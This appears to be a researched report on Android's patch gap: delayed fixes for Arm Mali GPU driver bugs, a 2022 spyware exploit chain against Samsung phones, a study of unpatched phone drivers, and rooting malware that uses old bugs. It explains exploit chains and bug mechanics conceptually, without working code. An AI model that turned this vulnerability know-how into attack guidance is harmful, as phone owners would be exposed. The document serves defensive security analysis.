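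Project Zero then waited another 30 days, as its policy required, and published its reports between late August and mid-September. The reports included code that demonstrated the bugs. The delay is meant to give people time to install a fix, but Arm's fix had reached only the phone makers. By mid-September, phone owners still had nothing to install, while attackers had the corrected code, a description of each bug and a way to trigger it.

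Project Zero discovered this when it checked whether Arm's fixes worked. In "Mind the Gap", posted on November 22, Ian Beer reported that every Mali phone the team had tested was still vulnerable, and that no security bulletin from Android or a phone maker mentioned CVE-2022-36449. The affected brands included Pixel, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo. By then Arm's first fix had been out for 120 days and its second for 96.

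Beer did not say how many phones were tested, and the result does not mean that every phone with a Mali GPU was vulnerable. Engadget's *Google says Google and other Android manufacturers haven't patched security flaws* reports that the flaws did not affect Samsung's Galaxy S22 series or its phones with Qualcomm Snapdragon chips, which don't use Mali.

The severity scores may have made the bugs look less urgent than they were. The Hacker News (2022) reported scores of 5.5 and 6.5 out of 10, which count as medium. But Beer explained that an attacker who could run code inside an app could use the page bugs to bypass Android's permissions and gain full access to the phone. No phone maker is on record as delaying the fixes because of the scores.

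#### What is known about their use

The evidence that attackers used Horn's five bugs is much weaker than for CVE-2022-38181, which Google caught in an exploit chain aimed at real people. Beer wrote only that several sources had told Project Zero that the five bugs matched vulnerabilities already on sale in the zero-day market, and he called this evidence anecdotal. The one public sign was a reply on social media in which someone mourned the address leak as a "feature" that had been there forever and that nobody had wanted to report. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-36449* (2022), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, at least confirms that the flaws were old, since it lists the Bifrost family of Mali drivers as affected from version r0p0 onwards.

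SecurityWeek's *Project Zero Flags 'Patch Gap' Problems on Android* blurred this distinction by saying that Beer's post documented the discovery of an exploit in the wild. The exploit Beer mentioned used the older bug from Stone's talk.

If the sources were right, sellers had found at least some of the bugs before Arm fixed them. The missing updates would then have kept existing exploits working for longer, rather than leading attackers to the bugs. The case against Project Zero's decision to publish would also be weaker, since some attackers already had the information in its reports. But publication could still have helped attackers who could not afford to buy an exploit.

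#### How the companies replied

Google's Android and Pixel teams replied that they were testing Arm's fix and would deliver it "in the coming weeks". They added that other phone makers would have to include the fix to meet future patch-level requirements. Engadget asked Samsung, Oppo and Xiaomi when they would ship the fix and why it had taken so long. It later added Google's statement to its article, but no answer from the other three.

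Some of the five bugs were still unpatched on Pixel phones in December, according to Mo. Google fixed at least one of them in the January 2023 update, again without giving its CVE number.

Samsung did comment the following spring on CVE-2022-22706, another Mali bug it had left unpatched. It told SamMobile (2023) that it had already blocked the exploit chains in question by updating its browser. As with Chrome in November, this blocked one route of attack but left the driver unchanged.

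Mo saw the delays as part of a pattern at Google. Arm had fixed another bug that Mo reported, CVE-2022-20186, in April 2022, but Google did not list it in the Android bulletin until June. A Pixel 6 with the May update was still vulnerable. The same thing happened with Dirty Pipe, a Linux bug that let a program overwrite files it was only allowed to read. Google merged the fix into its Android kernel on February 24, 2022, one day after Linux published it. The bulletin did not include it until May, and a public exploit still worked on a Pixel 6 with the April update.

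### Two missing lines

Even the January 2023 update that fixed CVE-2022-38181 on Pixel phones was incomplete. Arm's r40p0 driver blocked the request that caused that bug and added the same two-line check to a second request, which changes how much memory a block has. Google copied the first check into the Pixel driver but not the second. Mo describes the omission in GitHub's *Pwning Pixel 6 with a leftover patch* (2023).

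Mo had noticed the second check soon after Arm released it, but had taken it for an extra precaution. It turned out to fix an exploitable bug. While the driver was enlarging a block of memory, it briefly released the lock that blocked other requests. If an app shrank the block at that moment, the driver kept using the old size. Mo used this to build another exploit, which gave an ordinary app root access on a Pixel 6, and sent it to Google on January 10.

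Google rated the bug as high severity three days later, then decided in February that it duplicated one its own staff had reported. Arm told Mo that something might have gone wrong when the fixes were adapted for r36p0, an older version of the driver. A scheduled feature update closed the hole on the Pixel 6 on March 20, 164 days after Arm had published the two lines, by installing a newer version of the whole driver that included the check. Again, Google did not announce the fix. Mo thought it lucky that the update was due so soon.

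No known attacks have used this bug. As in the epoll case, hand-picking fixes had missed one, and adopting the whole newer version brought it in.

### Mali bugs after 2022

Attackers kept using Mali bugs. A spyware chain that Google found on Samsung phones in December 2022 used two of them, CVE-2022-22706 and CVE-2023-26083. Stone and Horn then found CVE-2023-4211, another bug that let an app reach memory the driver had already released. Arm disclosed the bug in October 2023 and warned of possible "limited, targeted exploitation". Google told TechTarget that a spyware vendor was behind the attacks, but did not name the vendor or the targets.

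That bug also affected Midgard, an old generation of Mali GPUs. According to BleepingComputer, phones with Midgard GPUs were unlikely to get a fix because Arm no longer supported that generation.

Arm announced in June 2024 that attackers were using CVE-2024-4610, a use-after-free. *ARM Mali GPU vulnerability active exploitation* (2024), a notice from WA SOC, the Western Australian government's security centre, lists driver versions r34p0 to r40p0 as affected. Version r40p0 is the October 2022 release that fixed CVE-2022-38181. Pixel phones had moved to a newer driver by March 2023, so code without the flaw was available at least 15 months before Arm's warning. Phone makers that had adopted the newer driver were protected without knowing it, but those that stayed on an older driver and added only the security fixes they knew about had no CVE number by which to identify this one. Attackers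 may have been using the bug before the newer driver existed, since it is not clear when the attacks began.

Google and Arm have since tried to catch missing fixes before phones ship. In 2024, after a joint review of the Mali driver and firmware, Google added nine tests for missing Mali fixes to the Security Test Suite, a tool that phone makers can use to check their software for missing patches. Such tests could have caught a mistake like the one in the January 2023 Pixel update if somebody had written one for those two lines.

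Two of the bugs the review found, CVE-2023-48409 and CVE-2023-48421, were in code that Google's Pixel team, rather than Arm, had added to the driver. Google fixed both in December 2023. A third, CVE-2024-0153, was in the GPU's firmware. Google and Arm showed that an attacker could use it to gain limited control of the GPU and then attack the kernel from there. The July 2024 Android bulletin included the fix.

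Researchers are still finding Mali bugs that let apps use memory after it has been released. Mo reported one, CVE-2025-0072, in December 2024, after testing it on a Pixel 8. Arm disclosed it in May 2025, according to GitHub Security Lab. On September 8, 2026, Arm published two more, CVE-2026-0001 and CVE-2026-12285, which appear in Lutra Security's *Mali GPU Kernel Driver allows access to already freed memory* (2026) and in a second Lutra Security entry with the same title. None of the three is known to have been used in attacks. The two from 2026 affect drivers from r41p0 onwards, so a phone maker that moved from r40p0 to r41p0 removed CVE-2024-4610 but introduced two bugs that Arm disclosed only years later.

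## The December 2022 spyware chain against Samsung phones

In December 2022, Google's Threat Analysis Group found a complete exploit chain that installed spyware on Samsung phones in the United Arab Emirates. Two of its six bugs were n-days, including a Mali bug that Arm had fixed 11 months earlier. Google counted the other four as zero-days, but one of them is hard to classify because Linux developers had unknowingly fixed half of it in 2021.

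The attack started with a text message containing a link that worked only once. According to *Buying Spying* (2024), by Google's Threat Analysis Group, the linked page ran the exploits, installed the spyware and then forwarded the browser to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The phone's owner saw no sign of the attack.

| Bug | Location | What it gave the attackers | Status when found | Fix |
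|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-4262 | Chrome's JavaScript engine | Code running inside the browser's sandbox | Zero-day | Chrome, December 2022 |
| CVE-2022-3038 | Chrome's network service | A way out of the sandbox | N-day | Chrome, August 2022 |
| CVE-2022-22706 | Mali GPU driver | System privileges | N-day | Arm, January 2022 |
| CVE-2023-0266 | Linux sound driver | Control of kernel memory | Counted as a zero-day | Half in March 2021, the rest in January 2023 |
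| CVE-2023-26083 | Mali GPU driver | Addresses in kernel memory | Zero-day | After a report to Arm in January 2023 |
| CVE-2023-21492 | Samsung's kernel | Information from the kernel | Zero-day | By March 2023 |

### Through Samsung's browser

The attackers made the link open in Samsung's browser instead of Chrome. Both browsers are built on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code, but the latest version of Samsung's still used Chromium 102, which Google had released seven months earlier, in May.

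The first exploit used CVE-2022-4262, a flaw in the V8 JavaScript engine. A malicious page could make V8 treat one type of data as another, which let the attackers run their code in the renderer. A copy of Chrome's notice on Vulners, a vulnerability database, shows that Clement Lecigne of the Threat Analysis Group reported the bug on November 29. Google fixed it in Chrome on December 2 and knew by then that an exploit existed, according to CERT-EU's *Type Confusion Vulnerability in Chrome Browser* (2022).

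In September 2023, Jenkins analysed the last part of the chain for Project Zero and listed this bug as an n-day. On October 6, the team corrected the post to say that the bug was a zero-day when Google discovered the chain. The confusion is understandable because, for most of December, Chrome had a fix and Samsung's browser did not. Anyone who opened such a link on a Samsung phone in the middle of the month would have been attacked through a bug that was already fixed upstream.

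CVE-2022-3038, which the attackers used to escape the browser's sandbox, was clearly an n-day. Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero had reported it in June 2022. Chrome Releases' *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2022), the notice for Chrome 105, rated it critical and listed the fix on August 30. (Google's later review of the year dates the patch to June, but FreeBSD's security notice gives June 28 as the date of Glazunov's report.) Samsung fixed both browser bugs at the end of December, four months after Chrome fixed the sandbox escape, even though Samsung could update its browser as an app without building new firmware for each phone.

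The old Chromium version also made the zero-day easier to use. Lecigne pointed out that Chromium 102 lacked recent defences that the attackers would have needed additional bugs to bypass. Delays in updating therefore left a known vulnerability open and reduced the number of new bugs the attackers had to find.

In the November 2022 attacks that used another Mali bug, CVE-2022-38181, attackers moved people in the opposite direction, from Samsung's browser to Chrome. An attacker who can choose which browser opens a link can pick the one their exploits work on.

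### A Mali bug that Arm had already marked as exploited

After escaping the sandbox, the attackers used CVE-2022-22706 to gain the privileges of Android's system services, which are far greater than an app's but do not include control of the kernel.

The bug was in how the Mali driver handled memory that an app shares with the GPU. Apps can read but not change some of a phone's memory, such as the pages that hold shared libraries (code that many programs use). When an app handed such a page to the driver, the driver checked whether the GPU was going to write to it but not whether the app was. The app could then write to the page through the driver.

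Arm had fixed nearly the same mistake once before. The driver had two copies of the code that takes hold of an app's memory, and Horn found in *CVE-2021-39793* that Arm had corrected only one when it fixed CVE-2021-28664 about ten months earlier. Horn thought an attacker could well have found the second copy by reading the first fix and searching the driver for similar code. CVE-2021-44828, a third Mali bug with the same public description, also came from a missing permission check, but in a different part of the driver.

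Google's review found that 17 of the 41 zero-days detected across all products in 2022 were variants of bugs that were already public. The Mali bug was one of them. It was a variant of CVE-2021-28664, which attackers had used as a zero-day in 2021.

#### From the Pixel 6 to Samsung

Attackers had first used the bug, which Google tracked as CVE-2021-39793, in the Pixel 6 exploit that later prompted Horn's audit of the Mali driver. Arm published an advisory for the bug on January 6, 2022, as CVE-2022-22706. In the advisory, as quoted by Beer (2022), Arm warned that a user without privileges could write to read-only memory. Arm also marked the bug as already exploited. Google fixed it on the Pixel 6 in the March 2022 patch level, two months after Arm's advisory.

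When Google found the new chain in December, 11 months after Arm released its fix, even the latest Samsung firmware didn't include that fix. Amnesty International's *Tech* confirms that the chain could take over a fully patched Samsung phone. Lecigne's general advice was that a fully updated device would have been safe from the attacks, but this can't have applied to Samsung owners until Samsung updated its browser.

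At least two spyware companies seem to have used the bug. An appendix to *Buying Spying* attributes the zero-day CVE-2021-39793 to Intellexa, the alliance of surveillance companies that includes Cytrox, while Google linked the Samsung chain to the Spanish company Variston. The appendix also lists the 2019 binder bug under three vendors. Variston could have found the Mali bug independently, bought an exploit or, by late 2022, worked from Arm's fix. Lecigne thought the 2022 campaigns might mean that surveillance vendors were sharing exploits and techniques, but no public evidence shows how Variston obtained its Mali exploit.

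#### Seventeen months to a deadline

Google publicly described the Samsung chain on March 29, 2023, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the Mali bug to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the next day, almost 15 months after Arm had marked it as exploited. NVD's *CVE-2022-22706* (2022) gives April 20 as the catalogue's deadline for applying vendors' updates, but the Android Security Bulletin still did not list the fix on that date.

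*Samsung keeps ignoring a huge security flaw in millions of Galaxy phones* (Matei, 2023) reported in early April that the bug was still unpatched on most Galaxy phones with Samsung's own Exynos chips. The Galaxy S22 was an exception because it has a different GPU. Samsung promised patches "starting April".

Samsung's December browser update had blocked the chain, but a malicious app could still exploit the chain's kernel bug. STAR Labs' *Mali-cious Intent* (2025) demonstrated this on a Pixel 6 running October 2021 firmware, using an app without special privileges.

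Samsung probably shipped the Mali fix in May. A Cybersecurity Help notice that appears to cover that month's Samsung update lists CVE-2022-22706 together with the sound-driver bug. The Android bulletin included the Mali fix in June, 17 months after Arm released it. The bulletin mentioned signs of "limited, targeted exploitation" (Constantinescu, 2023, *Android's Latest Security Update Patches Spyware-Exploited Mali GPU Kernel Driver Flaw*). Unlike the epoll bug, the Mali bug had a CVE number, an advisory and a warning about attacks from the start, but its fix took longer to reach the bulletin.

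### The sound bug that Linux half fixed by accident

System privileges let the attackers reach CVE-2023-0266, a bug in the Advanced Linux Sound Architecture (ALSA), the part of the kernel that operates sound hardware. The bug let them read and write kernel memory, which gave them control of the phone.

The mistake dated from 2017. ALSA uses a lock to stop one request from deleting a sound setting while another is using it. That year, developers moved the lock to an earlier step in the code. A 64-bit kernel handles requests from older 32-bit programs through a separate route, which the developers did not update. Requests on that route now ran without the lock, so both reads and writes could use a setting that the kernel had already freed (a use-after-free).

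In March 2021, Linux developers moved the lock again. Kysela (2021), in *ALSA*, proposed the change because it was needed for a patch to control the small light that shows when sound is muted, and said it would also simplify some other functions. The message did not mention locks or security. But the lock's new position protected write requests on both routes, leaving only read requests on the 32-bit route unprotected.

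According to Jenkins, nobody recognised the security effect, so the change never reached the Android kernel. The January 2023 repairs confirm this. For Linux 5.13 and later, Lecigne (2023), in *ALSA*, only had to add the missing protection for read requests, and cited Kysela's change as the model. For Linux 5.12 and older, Lecigne wrote a separate patch, also supplied to the Android kernel, that had to add both this protection and the part Kysela's change had already fixed in newer versions. This repair entered the 5.10 series, which the Pixel 6 used, with Linux 5.10.162, according to a copy of Lecigne's *ALSA* patch on a mailing list for openEuler, another version of Linux.

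Merging every LTS release would not have protected a phone in December 2022. Unlike the epoll correction, Kysela's change had not gone into the older LTS kernels, because it looked like cleanup for a new feature, not a fix. A phone maker could have got it only by moving to a newer kernel series or by noticing what the change did and applying it.

#### Zero-day or n-day?

Google counts the ALSA bug as a zero-day. This is consistent with how it treated the binder and epoll bugs, which nobody had recognised as security problems either. The label also fits because the read half of the ALSA bug had no fix anywhere until January 2023.

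But the attackers used the write half. Current Linux kernels had been free of that exact flaw for 21 months, which would make it an n-day that possibly only the attackers knew about.

There is no evidence that the attackers learned of the bug from Kysela's patch. The patch's message gave no hint of the bug, so they would have had to read the code and notice the effect of moving the lock. They could just as well have found the bug without any patch, by comparing the 32-bit and 64-bit routes and seeing that one lacked a lock. Jenkins considered the 32-bit route a continuing risk because developers may have to make the same correction in two places and can forget one.

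A careful reading of the patch in 2021 would have helped defenders more than attackers. Anyone who understood why write requests had become safe would probably have asked whether read requests were safe too, and the whole bug could have been fixed almost two years earlier.

### The two information leaks

To control the kernel through the ALSA bug, the attackers first had to get past the defence that hides where the kernel's code and data are in memory.

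CVE-2023-26083 leaked kernel addresses through a performance-tracing feature in the Mali driver. The feature recorded GPU activity across the whole phone, including activity from other apps, and labelled each item with its real address in kernel memory. Any program could read these records. The attackers used them to work out where the kernel was and to put a small amount of their own data in a known place. Project Zero reported the problem to Arm on January 17, 2023, and Arm fixed it by closing the feature to unprivileged programs.

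The chain also used CVE-2023-21492, an information leak in Samsung's kernel. Lecigne reported that the attackers used leaks for both the Mali and the ALSA exploits, but did not say which leak each exploit used. Neither leak had a fix that Samsung could have shipped sooner, so both were ordinary zero-days.

The attackers used the Mali driver again to exploit the ALSA bug, this time using one of the driver's features to refill the memory that the sound code had freed. The bug had nothing to do with the GPU, but the exploit would have needed changes to work on a phone with a Qualcomm Adreno GPU. Part of the exploit also varied between phone models.

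Android listed these newly discovered bugs much faster than the old Mali one. The ALSA fix reached the bulletin in May 2023, four months after the Linux fix, according to SoS-VO's *Android’s June 2023 Security Update Patches Exploited Arm GPU Vulnerability* (2023). The fix for the Mali leak followed in July, according to SC Magazine's *Google issues patches for 46 bugs, 3 faced targeted exploitation, 1 critical*. That was about six months after Arm learned of the leak.

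### Targets and vendor

Google identified the targets only by country, so it isn't known who received the messages. Amnesty, whose Security Lab had alerted Google to the attacks, pointed out that surveillance companies' tools had long been used against human rights defenders in the Emirates. One such defender, Ahmed Mansoor, had been targeted with spyware from NSO Group and the Italian company Hacking Team before the authorities jailed him. This history makes activists plausible targets of the 2022 chain but doesn't show that they were targeted.

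The exploit chain was part of a larger spyware campaign. Amnesty believed the campaign had been active since at least 2020 and had used more than 1,000 malicious domains, some of which imitated news sites. It found related activity in Indonesia, Belarus and Italy. Google obtained the complete spyware, which could decrypt and collect data from chat apps and browsers.

Amnesty did not name the company behind the spyware chain. Google linked the chain to Variston, a Barcelona company, because the page that delivered the exploits was identical to one in Heliconia, Variston's software for delivering exploits and installing spyware. Google knew about Heliconia from code sent anonymously to Chrome's bug-reporting programme in 2021. The code included a script meant to remove revealing words before release, and "variston" was on its list.

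In March 2023, Lecigne suggested that the chain's operator may have been a customer or partner of Variston, or someone else who worked closely with it. A year later, *Buying Spying* attributed the chain to Variston and identified the spyware as BridgeHead. It also said that Variston worked with Protected AE, a company with the same two leaders, which combined its own spyware with Heliconia and sold the package to governments or local brokers. The shared delivery page is good evidence that the exploits ran on Variston's software, but it doesn't show which government, if any, chose the targets.

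Variston has since closed. A legal notice confirmed its liquidation, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware startup Variston shuts down amid Google exposure* (2025). The company's decline reportedly began after Google exposed it in 2022.

### Did known bugs open the hardest boundaries?

Jenkins concluded that the early part of the chain showed a "reliance on n-days to bypass the hardest security boundaries". When Project Zero first published that sentence, it classed all three early exploits as n-days. After the October correction, only the sandbox escape and the Mali bug still counted as n-days. The attackers needed a zero-day to get into the browser, and Google also counted the bugs they used in the last step, to get into the kernel, as zero-days. Jenkins did not rank the boundaries, but the kernel's seems to be among the hardest,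 since the kernel enforces all the phone's other restrictions.

A current version of Chromium in Samsung's browser or Arm's January 2022 driver fix in its firmware would have broken the chain as built, even though nobody had yet fixed the zero-days. The exploits worked only in sequence, and the two n-days came between the zero-days. The attackers needed the sandbox escape to get out of the renderer, and the Mali bug to gain the system privileges they used to reach the sound driver.

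Kysela's change might also have broken the exploit, but that is less certain. Jenkins found that read requests could give an attacker similar power, so the exploit's developers might have been able to rewrite it to use read requests, which were still vulnerable. Counting by upstream fixes rather than Google's labels, three of the six bugs had a public fix for the flaw that the attackers used. The other three had no such fix, so faster patching alone would have left them available to attackers.

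Attackers without a known bug to use can still find or buy a new one. In March 2023, Google found Heliconia delivering an exploit chain to iPhones in Indonesia that used three zero-days and no known n-days. It worked on iOS 16.3.0 and 16.3.1. Apple sends updates directly to iPhones, so attackers had no delay by a separate phone maker to exploit. This single comparison suggests that Variston used n-days on Samsung phones because they were available, not because it couldn't get zero-days. iPhones can still be exposed to n-days, since owners can put off updates. RCS Lab, an Italian spyware company, used four known iOS bugs alongside two zero-days in a fake phone-company app found in 2021.

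But replacing a lost exploit takes a spyware vendor time and money. In a leaked offer, Intellexa priced a system for infecting phones, up to ten at once, at €8 million and promised a new exploit if a patch disabled the old one within the first year. When Chrome fixed two of Intellexa's zero-days in April 2023, the company needed about 45 days to supply a replacement, and Google's Threat Analysis Group saw activity by Intellexa's customers fall in the meantime. Those customers had less than a week to use the new exploit before Chrome fixed that bug too. By contrast, the Mali exploit was still usable on Samsung phones 11 months after Arm published the fix.

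## Known bugs left open on current and unsupported phones

The spyware chain against Samsung phones depended on one old Mali bug. *The Doom of Device Drivers*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper by Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues at Graz University of Technology in Austria, looked for similar bugs in drivers other than the GPU's. It found that 59.1% of recent phones had at least one highly critical bug for which a fix was already public. Phones past support are worse off because they get no more fixes, and criminals have spread apps that take over such phones using bugs patched as long ago as 2016.

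### Drivers that ordinary apps can reach

The researchers collected 493 firmware images (the packages of system software that makers install on phones) for 131 models released between October 2022 and December 2024 by Samsung, Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo, Realme, OnePlus and Asus. These seven makers together had more than 75% of the Android market. The sample did not include Pixel phones.

Each image contains the SELinux rules and file permissions that the phone enforces, and the researchers used these to work out which drivers an ordinary app could use. They found 11 besides the GPU driver, including some for AI coprocessors, one for JPEG-decoding hardware, and one for the digital signal processor (DSP). They then ran a test app on 15 real phones and got the same results.

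A phone's chip mostly determines which drivers it has. Apps could reach Qualcomm's DSP driver on 40% of the Vivo models and 83% of the Asus models, with the other makers in between. On some phones an app can't open this driver itself, but Android lets a more privileged process open it and share the access, so an attacker needs no extra bug. The Cellebrite exploit that the Serbian authorities used in December 2023 attacked the same driver through a bug that was then a zero-day.

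The researchers next looked for known bugs much as an attacker might. The Linux kernel's licence requires companies that distribute a modified kernel to publish their changes, so much of Qualcomm's and MediaTek's driver code is online, with a message explaining each change. The researchers searched the messages from 2020 to December 2024 for terms such as "use-after-free" and "out-of-bounds", then read the code to confirm that each matching change fixed a security bug.

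Together with public bug reports, this gave them 50 bugs in seven of the drivers. Sixteen were use-after-free or closely related bugs, and nine allowed out-of-bounds writes, which change memory outside the space the driver has set aside. The DSP driver had 19 of the 50. The researchers found no matching public code for several other drivers, including two on Samsung phones, so the count leaves out any known bugs in them.

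### How to find a missing fix in compiled code

Phone makers ship drivers as compiled code, the machine instructions that the chip runs. These files don't contain the source lines that a fix added, so the researchers looked for traces of the fix instead.

Some fixes add a new function name or error message, and this text often survives in the compiled file. In July 2024, Qualcomm fixed a bug that let the DSP driver add an entry to a list that was already full. The fix checked the length of the list and logged a warning if there was no room. A driver file that contains this warning almost certainly has the fix. If the warning is missing, the file may lack the fix, but the maker may also have left out the affected code, or a later change may have reworded the warning. The researchers checked these cases by hand. They ignored any message that the driver had already used elsewhere before the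 fix.

Other fixes only add a check or set a flag. For these, the researchers compared the machine code of the affected function in successive versions of the driver. If the function was identical in two versions, the maker had not added the fix between them. If it had changed, the researchers used Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into approximate source code, to check whether the change was the fix.

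The researchers applied these methods to 21 of the 50 bugs, in the DSP driver and two MediaTek drivers. Fifteen of the 21 were use-after-free bugs or out-of-bounds writes. The researchers classed both types as highly critical because attackers have well-tested techniques for using them to take control of the kernel.

Checking the driver file took longer than reading makers' changelogs, the method Klischies and colleagues had used, but it shows whether a phone really has a fix.

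### More than half of recent phones

The researchers took the newest firmware they could get for each model and counted a bug only if its fix was public before that firmware came out. They found at least one highly critical bug in 59.1% of the phones and only less serious bugs in another 2.3%, for a total of 61.4%. None of these models had been on sale for much more than two years.

A fix that became public only weeks before a release still counted as missing, so some makers may have been only slightly late. On the other hand, the researchers checked for just 21 bugs, and some phones had none of the three drivers. Among Samsung phones with at least one of the drivers, 74.1% had an unpatched bug, compared with 45.5% of all Samsung phones. For Xiaomi, the figures were 79.5% and 71.4%.

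Phones that lacked one fix often lacked several. Nearly half of the Xiaomi phones and 29.5% of the Samsung phones had three or more of the bugs. This helps an attacker who needs to combine bugs, as in the Samsung spyware chain.

The researchers measured each delay from the day a fix appeared in public source code to the last firmware image that still lacked it. The longest delay was 830 days. Information leaks took longest to fix, but even use-after-free bugs and out-of-bounds writes could stay open for more than 500 days. The true delays are probably longer, because the images for a model were sometimes months apart and the researchers assumed that any fix missing from the newest image would be in the next release.

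Fixes took more than twice as long to reach phones with MediaTek chips as phones with Qualcomm chips, according to the paper. The difference varied by type of bug. The average delay for use-after-free bugs was 0.71 years on MediaTek phones and 0.38 years on Qualcomm phones. For information leaks, it was about two years on MediaTek phones and 0.65 years on Qualcomm phones. The MediaTek averages come from few bugs, as the two MediaTek drivers accounted for only 12 of the original 50.

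#### Fixes that came with a new phone

Xiaomi rarely fixed these bugs in phones it had already sold. If a model's earliest firmware had one of them, its later firmware usually did too. The fix reached customers when Xiaomi released a new model with a newer version of the driver. The owner of an affected phone could install every update for a year and still have the bug. Samsung also left these bugs unfixed in existing models, but much less often.

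Most phones this recent use Google's Generic Kernel Image, which was supposed to end long delays in kernel fixes, but these bugs are in the chip vendors' separate driver modules.

When the researchers reported their findings, Google replied that the issues were outside what it enforces and told them to contact the phone makers. This fits Google's patch-level rules, which don't cover bugs that only a chip vendor has announced. Samsung began patching its affected phones and met with the researchers to discuss driver security. Asus, Realme and MediaTek acknowledged the findings.

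### How much the survey proves

Finding faulty code in a phone does not prove that an attacker can use it. To test this, the researchers tried to trigger five bugs in the DSP driver on a Samsung Galaxy S23. They had rooted the phone so they could replace its driver with versions from 12 other models by Samsung, Xiaomi and Asus, all with the same Qualcomm chip.

The researchers triggered all five bugs on the S23 with its own older drivers. Four crashed the phone, and the fifth revealed an address in kernel memory. One took more than 12 hours to trigger, so they left it out of the tests with other models' drivers. Samsung's October 2024 release was the first with all five fixes, up to seven months after they became public. The newest drivers from six Xiaomi and two Asus models, dated November or December 2024, still had at least two of the bugs. The results agreed with those from the compiled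 code, which suggests the detection method was sound.

The same trigger code worked on drivers from different makers, so an attacker could probably reuse much of an exploit across brands. But turning a crash into a working exploit takes much more work. The researchers did not use any of the bugs to take over a phone, and they did not try to trigger the other 16 they had checked for. They noted that unknown obstacles might prevent exploiting them.

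They also argued that phone makers shouldn't wait for such proof. Attackers have taken over modern systems with bugs that looked almost harmless, including one that only overwrote a single byte with zero. Adding a finished patch is usually less work than proving that a bug is safe to ignore. That is good advice for phone makers, but the 59.1% counts phones with dangerous faults in their code, and the share that an attacker could take over may be lower.

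The figures also can't be used to rank phone makers. The researchers had 231 firmware images from Xiaomi and 217 from Samsung, but only 45 from the other five makers combined. Some of those 45 dated from early 2023, too early to include fixes from 2024. Vivo's 40% therefore doesn't show that its phones were safer than Samsung's, and Asus's 100% is based on only six images.

### Phones that no longer receive fixes

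Once a phone is past support, its patch gap never closes. According to Google's figures for October 2026, 43.6% of active devices run Android 13 or older. *Android 17 is barely making a dent as Android 11 still powers* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the figures cover devices that contacted the Google Play store during a seven-day period. Google's fixes in the November bulletin covered only Android 14 to 17, according to Cybernews. If there are about three billion Android devices in use, roughly 1.3 billion of them run a version that Google no longer fixes.

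This share has hardly changed in years. *More than one billion Android devices at risk of malware threats* (2020), an investigation by the British consumer group Which?, put it at just over 40%. People replace their old phones, but Google keeps ending support for more versions, as its previous figures, from December 2025, show.

| Android version | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or newer | 44.0% | 56.4% |
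| 13 | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| 12 or older | 42.1% | 31.8% |

In December 2025, Google still supported Android 13, and the 42.1% of devices on Android 12 or older were unsupported, according to PhoneArena's *Google says 1 billion Android users need to buy a new phone*. By the following October, the share on Android 12 or older had fallen by about ten percentage points. But Google had since ended support for Android 13, which more than 417 million devices were still using at that point, according to heise online's *Android 13*. As a result, the unsupported share was slightly higher than in December.

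A phone's Android version is only a rough guide to whether it still gets fixes. Puhelinvertailu's *Karut luvut* (2026), an article on a Finnish phone comparison site, pointed out that some makers keep sending security updates after a phone's last major Android upgrade, so some phones on Android 13 may still get fixes. Cybernews noted that many cheap phones run a supported version but are past the date until which their makers promised updates. A count of phones by the date of their last kernel fix would be a better measure, but nobody seems to have published one.

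Old phones also become easier to attack over time. When developers fix a flaw in code that has been in Android or Linux for years, they reveal a bug that will remain on many unsupported phones. For example, the most serious bug in the November 2026 bulletin is in media code that dates from 2017. Google did not say whether the bug affects versions before Android 14, but Cybernews thought it might.

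Google told Forbes that Play Protect, its malware scanner, still works on old devices, and PhoneArena gives Android 7 as the minimum version. The scanner can block malicious apps it recognises, but it can't fix kernel bugs, and malicious apps have got into Google's own store.

### Apps that root phones with old bugs

#### AbstractEmu

In October 2021, the security company Lookout described a family of 19 malicious apps it called AbstractEmu. Most posed as tools such as password managers and data savers, and appeared to work. Seven contained code for rooting the phone. One of the seven, an app launcher called Lite Launcher, had more than 10,000 downloads on Google Play before Google removed it. Others were in the Amazon and Samsung app stores and on smaller sites. SecurityWeek's *Tens of Thousands Download “AbstractEmu” Android Rooting Malware* gives total downloads only as tens of thousands.

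When the user opened such an app, it checked that it was on a real phone and not in a researcher's test environment, then tried a series of exploits. The Record's *Android smartphones infected with rare rooting malware* lists the five bugs they used, two with CVE numbers from 2015, one from 2019 and two from 2020. The 2019 bug was CVE-2019-2215, the binder flaw that Google had linked to NSO Group's spyware, and criminals were using it in free apps two years after Google put the fix in its bulletin.

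Lookout's *Rooting Malware Makes a Comeback* (2021) says that the malware's developers took public exploit code for the binder bug and for one of the 2020 bugs, then changed it to work on more phones. Another exploit used a flaw in MediaTek chips that were in phones from dozens of manufacturers.

If an exploit worked, the malware silently installed a second app, disguised as a settings tool, with access to text messages, contacts, location, the camera and the microphone. Lookout suspected that the operators wanted money, because they spread the apps indiscriminately, partly through social media ads, and sought many of the same permissions as programs that steal from bank accounts. But the operators switched off part of their server before Lookout could obtain the final component, so their purpose is unproven.

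Lookout also called such malware rare. Over the previous five years, it had become harder for criminals to find exploits that worked on many different phones.

#### NoVoice

The developers of NoVoice got around this problem by preparing many exploits and choosing the right ones for each phone. In *Operation NoVoice*, a March 2026 technical report from the security company McAfee, Zahid identified more than 50 malicious apps on Google Play, with at least 2.3 million downloads in total. They included phone cleaners, games and photo galleries. None asked for unusual permissions, and opening the app was enough to start the attack.

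The app reported the phone's chip, kernel version and security patch date to the attackers' server, which sent back matching exploits. Zahid recovered 22 of them, for bugs that Android had patched between 2016 and 2021. One he studied closely used a bug in Linux's networking code to read kernel memory and a Mali GPU bug to gain control of it. It then gave the malware root access and turned SELinux off.

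Next, the malware replaced a system library that every app loads, so the attackers' code ran inside each app the owner opened. On phones with Android 7 or older, it survived a factory reset, and the owner had to reinstall the phone's system software to remove it. Zahid recovered only one data-stealing component. It copied the WhatsApp keys and account details that an attacker needs to open the victim's account on another device. The operators could have sent other components to other phones, and their server was still running when McAfee published its report.

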